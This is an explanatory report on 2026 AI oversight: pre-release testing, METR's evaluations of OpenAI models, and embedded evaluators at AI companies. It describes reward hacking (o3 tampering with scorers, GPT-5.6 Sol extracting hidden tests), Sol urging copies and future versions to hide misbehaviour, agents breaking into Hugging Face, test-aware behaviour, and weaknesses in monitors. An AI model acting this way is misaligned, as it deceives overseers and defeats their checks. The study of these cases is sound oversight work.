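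The order's wording is less definite than this objection requires. The phrase "such a determination" follows a passage about choosing the threshold, so it may refer only to that choice. Under clause (b), developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, and no official is named. The unpublished framework could give that decision to someone other than the NSA director. But the NSA helps run the benchmark and its director makes the final decision on the threshold, so Liu's reading is the natural one until the government publishes something that contradicts it.

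Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one run by the non-profit MITRE, check the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable. However, the centres depend on the Pentagon for much of their work, so they could resist pressure from OpenAI more easily than pressure from the NSA. Her other proposal, that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, would be cheaper and would not require anyone to reveal the benchmark.

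Critics of the order are less opposed to its defensive measures. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, wrote that few people would object to stronger federal systems, cyber evaluations or a clearinghouse considered on their own.

### Washington and London

The order does not mention foreign governments, but problems soon arose over when allies could test American models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access.

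Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Accounts of the reason differ slightly. Business Standard reports that the administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure first. A model that is very good at hacking may find holes in American networks, so the government would want to fix them before others could use the model to look for them.

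The British institute usually works without holding the weights, so the main risk in giving it access is that someone could steal a login to a version of the model without safeguards. The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Its testers were also publishing detailed results while their American counterparts were publishing little.

The same official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The UK institute had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch in September. The official's claim is consistent with this if American testers had Astra even earlier, but the UK institute was clearly not used to waiting.

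The dispute was short. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share models with the British before release. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the reversal has held so far. But access depends on the goodwill of both the White House and the companies, and either could end it before the next release.

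### CAISSI's budget, leadership and publications

The NSA gained responsibilities while CAISSI, the civilian centre, struggled. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. An earlier comparison by Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISSI's. Paying the people who design the tests probably costs more than the tokens used to run them.

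The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One started in April and lost the job within days. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as director in May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been doing the job as well as his own.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In late November, NIST issued its document on best practices for evaluating uplift, so publication has not stopped entirely. The document is useful to other evaluators, but it doesn't show the public how a particular model performed.

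Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, the science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

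Some critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move expect it to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a tester with $10 million and no permanent director is easy to ignore wherever it sits. Working near political leaders also need not stop a tester from publishing. Britain's prime minister saw the December results on GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did, but they were still published. The greater danger in Washington is the combination of informal reporting lines and a halt in published evaluations, which would leave outsiders unable to tell if a finding had been softened or dropped.

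Pressure for firmer rules has grown since. On 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the results of a covert test of four popular chatbots. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that all four at first refused to help plan an attack, but investigators using known tricks got a viable plan from each in under 12 hours. The plans were for bombings and physical attacks on the electrical grid, which a benchmark of hacking ability would not measure. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory pre-release testing.

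The administration still relies on voluntary promises. It met AI companies in early December to discuss the White House Accord, under which the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

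## METR's evaluations of OpenAI models

METR, the American non-profit, tests unreleased models under confidentiality agreements with their developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI models going back to GPT-4 in March 2023. METR mainly looks for two abilities that could lead to people losing control of AI: speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which a model obtains money and computers and keeps itself running without human help.

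METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it does not measure how long the model itself can run.

### o3: fifteen days with early checkpoints

METR spent 15 days testing early checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and published its findings on 16 April 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for the two models, the company also shared some of its own test results and helped METR interpret its findings. METR measured a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both were longer than it had measured for any other public model and longer than it had projected from past trends.

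o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring program, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR gave these attempts a score of zero.

METR complained that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and it expected more elicitation to raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The 90-minute figure is therefore best read as a minimum. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but said that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

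OpenAI also faced criticism in 2025 for testing checkpoints that it then developed further. According to the news site The Decoder, a former technical employee called this bad practice, and the company replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

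OpenAI described its publication terms for o3 in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from the pre-release period, but not results from tests they ran on the released model. OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system card, though it showed evaluators any summary of their work beforehand.

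### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR had three weeks to test GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, METR could read the model's reasoning in some tests and received all the key background information it asked for. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, be capable of rogue replication, seriously mislead researchers about its abilities, or sabotage their work. It thought these conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5 also failed every attempt at at least seven of the tasks because of what METR was confident were real limits of the model, so the test could still measure a more capable one.

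The scores alone could not support all this. A model that had learned in training to hide its abilities would also score low, and METR could not see the training. It therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions that only the company could answer. The left column of the table summarises OpenAI's main answers, and the right column gives the mistake METR could make if each answer were false.

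| OpenAI's answer | Possible mistake if the answer is false |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | Low scores understate what the model can do |
| It had not directly trained the model to hide or disguise misaligned reasoning | METR takes harmless-looking reasoning at face value |
| The measured abilities fit the trend expected from the computing power used in training | METR misses a sudden jump in ability |
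| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | METR publishes a conclusion that OpenAI's staff have reason to doubt |
| It knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | OpenAI's staff use a much stronger version than the one METR tested |

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but METR could not check the answers. When it used the checklist again in November 2025, for OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming they were true.

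A company's written answers to an evaluator's questions are useful because the company would find it harder to explain a false answer to a specific question than to explain having said nothing. Honest answers can still be wrong. METR first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and received answers to its most critical questions on 10 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint it was testing was the final one. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, about two days after learning of the bug. The whole evaluation took two weeks.

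Sato, a member of METR's staff, said in an online comment that METR had redacted parts of the GPT-5 report. The redactions covered the checklist's exact wording and some of its details, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. According to Sato, the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

METR also pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, its test would have come too late to prevent some of the harms. A model that could speed up AI research would be dangerous as soon as OpenAI's staff began using it or a thief copied its weights, which could have happened before METR received access.

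### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought and received updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's risks. METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June but did not state how long its access had lasted. METR again worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

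When METR ran its usual software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding these attempts raised it to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

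The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes *k* about 0.8.

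Suppose a model with that *k* makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves 8 honestly, fails 4 without cheating and cheats on the other 8. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (8 of 20), 67% if the cheating attempts are excluded (8 of 12) and 80% if cheating counts as success (16 of 20). Putting these rates into the formula gives horizons of about 5, 19 and 45 hours. The real calculation combines tasks of many lengths. The longest take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond anything METR tested.

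None of the rules is clearly right. The standard rule shows how often a model does the work as asked, which is what most users want to know. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

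Counting cheating runs as successes multiplied METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon more than twentyfold. The same choice had mattered much less a few months earlier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found 14 cases of cheating in 385 runs of that model, and counting them as successes would have raised its estimated time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores, which were much of the evidence for it.

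### Permission to publish, and payment

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review its reports only for confidential information and intellectual property, not for their conclusions about risk. METR did not change the conclusions or tone of the Sol report as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to rely on its work as formal oversight.

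OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors may publish research for non-commercial purposes if OpenAI approves the text in writing first and it reveals no confidential information. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract and the outputs of any model still unreleased on the planned publication date. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows disclosures that a law or court order requires.

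These terms do little harm when a model comes out on schedule. They would matter most if an evaluator found something alarming and OpenAI then decided to keep the model for internal use, because the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to publish its findings on an unreleased model.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. METR declines payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. There is no sign that depending on OpenAI for access has stopped METR from criticizing the company. METR complained publicly about the o3 test, and OpenAI gave it more time and information for GPT-5.

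### OpenAI's three kinds of outside assessment

OpenAI classifies METR's tests as independent evaluations, in which outsiders apply their own methods to a question such as how well a model can hack or act on its own. OpenAI also uses methodology reviews and what it calls expert probing.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine an experiment run by the company. OpenAI used one for its open model gpt-oss, which its staff had trained further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology and hacking. Few organisations outside the big AI companies could have repeated this work, so OpenAI gave reviewers records of the test runs and details of the training. METR was one of the reviewers, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Over several weeks the reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for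 rejecting others. Such a review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers see only the records that the company gives them.

In expert probing, specialists try a model on realistic problems from their own field and answer a survey about it. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help someone like themselves. Expert probing draws on practical knowledge that a fixed test may lack, but an expert's estimate of what a novice could do is weaker evidence than watching novices try.

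### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies have had no common way to describe how much access a test involved. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time for testing. Each level includes everything in the one before.

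| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Inputs, outputs and chain of thought; earlier checkpoints; helpful-only versions; classifiers on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, details of the safeguards, statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 working days | Abilities and weaknesses that ordinary prompting does not bring out |
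| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the evaluator's data; the probabilities behind each output; the classifiers' responses | Settings used in the public product; detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 working days | Problems that show up only in the model's internal workings |
| AL3 (white-box) | Full view of the model's internal calculations; freedom to train it towards any goal; the classifiers themselves | Contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Whatever current methods for studying a model's internals miss |

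OpenAI's arrangements with METR roughly met AL1 in depth but fell short of it in time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats twenty working days, or four weeks, as adequate for most model evaluations. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and 15 days with o3. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to repeat tests that went wrong.

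An evaluator running black-box tests can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. If the model fails, the evaluator may not know whether it lacked the ability, needed a better prompt or deliberately underperformed. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

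AL2 would help with some of this. Further training can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and output probabilities let an evaluator measure rare behaviour directly. A model's probability of giving a particular answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of its probabilities for each successive word fragment, so

log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

If a dangerous answer has ten fragments and the model gives each a probability of 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 9,500. A black-box tester would need thousands of attempts to have a good chance of seeing it. Someone who can see the probabilities can calculate the answer's probability from a single pass through the model, though only for that exact wording.

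Developers have reasons to be cautious. OpenAI by default gives outsiders the kind of access and information that it intends to make public. It provides deeper access when a test requires it, under strict security. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several dangers:

- output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, which competitors would like to know;
- a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack;
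- notes on how to defeat the classifiers would help attackers if they leaked;
- evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

Longer tests also take up staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change a good deal in the meantime.

Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through a remote connection, so the weights never leave the developer's computers. Companies can also use accounts that expire automatically, log what each evaluator does and appoint one person to coordinate the work. This reply is convincing for AL2, because companies have already offered outsiders most of what it includes at one time or another. AL3 is a harder case because, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model, and some technical tools for keeping such access private were still too inefficient for very large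 models.

### Evaluation awareness and visible reasoning

Deeper access is also useful because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in. In one run it correctly named the METR task, though in others it guessed wrong. Apollo found that GPT-5 was less likely to mention being tested in the runs where it acted deceptively. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the model behaving better when it suspects a test. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of Apollo's runs, compared with 8% for o3, and awareness of being tested could explain part of that improvement.

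A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model recognises the test. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and never flags a safe one. A dangerous model then passes 10% of the time, so a safe model is ten times as likely to pass. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches it only 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). The dangerous model passes the other 82% of the time, so a safe model is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass.

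A model that is deliberately underperforming may say so in its visible reasoning, so reading that reasoning can recover some of the evidence that underperformance hides. METR used another language model to read the reasoning from 789 runs of GPT-5 and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a similar monitor and human readers to check 81 transcripts. The monitor flagged 7 runs, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of underperformance, so it would probably miss some real ones.

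METR found that monitors work best when a task is hard enough that the model has to think it through in writing. In those experiments, a model trying to fool the monitor nearly always wrote out its plan. But METR also found that a small model could learn to fool a much larger monitor if its training rewarded it for this. Whether visible reasoning is good evidence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model. METR's only information about that training was OpenAI's answers on the checklist.

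METR returned to this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because the same monitoring might also catch worse behaviour. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

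The monitoring offers limited reassurance because it would be least likely to catch a model that was good at evading it. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to hide them. It added that an ordinary pre-release test cannot determine whether a model is hiding problems, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

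## Evaluators working inside the companies

During 2026, evaluators began to get some of the internal access they had lacked in ordinary pre-release tests. In March, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that use a computer to carry out long tasks by themselves). By mid-October, six METR employees had company laptops and office space at Anthropic. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. These embedded evaluators can examine how a company trains, uses and supervises its models, including models it never releases.

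### What a test of the finished model misses

A model can do harm during internal deployment, when staff run it as an agent on the company's own machines. The damage it could do depends on its skill, what permissions it has, and whether anyone is monitoring it. A tester with a remote connection to the model can measure only its skill.

Other failures occur during training and may leave little trace in the finished model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article, describes one that OpenAI found in GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, the model began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Later training might remove such a habit, or might only teach the model to show it less. An evaluator would need the records of reinforcement learning to find out which. In that stage, a model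 attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If attempts with hidden errors scored well, the company was rewarding concealment and should expect its next model to learn it too.

Apollo Research argues that an outsider could review a developer's sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, making the developer's claims more credible without revealing its methods. In May, Apollo Research (2026) gave evaluation awareness as another reason for deeper access.

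A company's safeguards need testing too, including the monitors that flag suspicious behaviour by its agents. Some arithmetic shows why an evaluator would want the monitors' records. Suppose a company's agents make a million runs in a month, and five of those runs involve serious misbehaviour. An evaluator who reads 10,000 runs chosen at random sees 1% of the total, so the chance of finding at least one of the five is

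1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 5%

Now suppose a monitor flags each bad run with a probability of 80% and also flags 1% of the harmless runs by mistake. An evaluator who reads everything flagged still has about 10,000 runs to read, but the chance of finding at least one bad run is now

1 − (1 − 0.8)⁵ ≈ 99.97%

This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. If all five bad runs fall into the same blind spot, the evaluator will probably find none of them. Evaluators therefore need to attack the monitors as well as read their records.

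### METR's reviews from spring to summer

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes its first assessment of whole companies, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

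The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without any human knowing, was plausible at these companies, because their agents seemed to have both the skill and a reason to start one. Model tests alone could not support this conclusion, because an agent's chances of running unnoticed depend on the company's monitoring. METR relied on the companies for much of its information about that monitoring, though it also used findings from a recent embedded exercise.

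From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot, in which the two could consult internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

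The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The findings cover the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the researchers worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the exercise ended. Two people found several flaws in three weeks, which suggests that OpenAI's own testing had missed a good deal, though it gives little idea of how many flaws remain.

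OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood, at first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. The investigation was limited to seven agreed questions about one week of activity. They could not query the model responsible for most of that activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

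There was also far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident.

OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information before publication, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), which relays Reuters. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. OpenAI still went further than it had with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tone did not change in review. A change of tone can matter even when the findings stay the same, because many readers judge how serious an incident was by the report's emphasis.

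### The September pledges

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access in the company, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic had asked for less in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each developer have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

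Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised "employee-like access" at his company too. A few days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". The White House Accord, signed at the end of the month, also provided for outside assessment but did not specify how it should work.

The terms were harder to negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of its talks. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval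 over the full text of reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Under the summer pilot's terms, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose such redactions.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That month METR also said, as quoted by Mother Jones, that evaluators' access to code and infrastructure should ideally be "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. This standard is more exact and more useful than "employee-level", because employees' access depends on their jobs.

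Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. The six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could matter as much as the laptops, because staff can mention documents that the evaluators wouldn't otherwise know to request.

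So far METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute.

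### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first phase of its own scheme, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" and said assessors could receive internal resources including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree its task requires.

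The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints many of the terms in his newsletter, thezvi. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to check four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developers:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

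METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A broader test of the monitors still depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training.

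The table compares these agreements with the earlier ones and with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Access | Length | Payment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report: METR at four companies | Best internal models with raw chains of thought; non-public information about abilities, use and monitoring | February to March 2026 | No fee; companies supplied access | Private report to each company; companies approved the non-public details in the public report |
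| Hugging Face investigation: METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Records of one week of agents' activity; no use of the main model involved | Six days on site | No fee to METR; OpenAI bore token costs of about $400,000 | OpenAI removed non-public information and changed the tone; main conclusions unchanged, according to the researchers |
| Monitoring pilot: METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August | No fee to METR | 61-page internal report; broad public summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
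| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | From October 2026 | No fee | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and monitoring data; approved staff | Four months | OpenAI offers payment and supplies tools and computing power | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; special rule for staff conversations |
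| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one run | Short pilot | No fee | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, OpenAI's tests and their results; approved staff | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | OpenAI offers payment and supplies tools and computing power | No public results about models used only internally |
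| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Short pilot | OpenAI offers payment | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

### Redaction and attestation

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

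The rule is stricter for information from conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish what they say only if Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run. This would be directly relevant to Apollo's claims about internal use and detection. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and, if it found one, publish the finding based on those records, though OpenAI might redact the run's name and the number of agents involved.

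If the records lay outside the agreed access, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirmed the engineer's account, the finding could go into the report. If OpenAI refused, the report could say so and add that Apollo was therefore less sure of its conclusion about monitoring. Readers would then know that something was missing without learning about the weekend.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer might be mistaken, or a second monitor might have covered the gap without her knowing. A company also has good reason not to want a chance remark published before anyone has checked it. But a request for attestation reveals that somebody talked, and if only four people knew about the weekend, their manager could probably guess who. An engineer who foresees this may keep quiet, and then Apollo would not know to look at the records.

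OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about her own managers would be unlikely to continue the conversation on those terms.

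Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Evaluators moved inside the companies largely because of models that the public can't use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

### Does this amount to employee-level access?

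Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, which no law required, and thought the four assessors were well chosen. But he concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are short, the assessors can talk only to certain staff, and they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. He also pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

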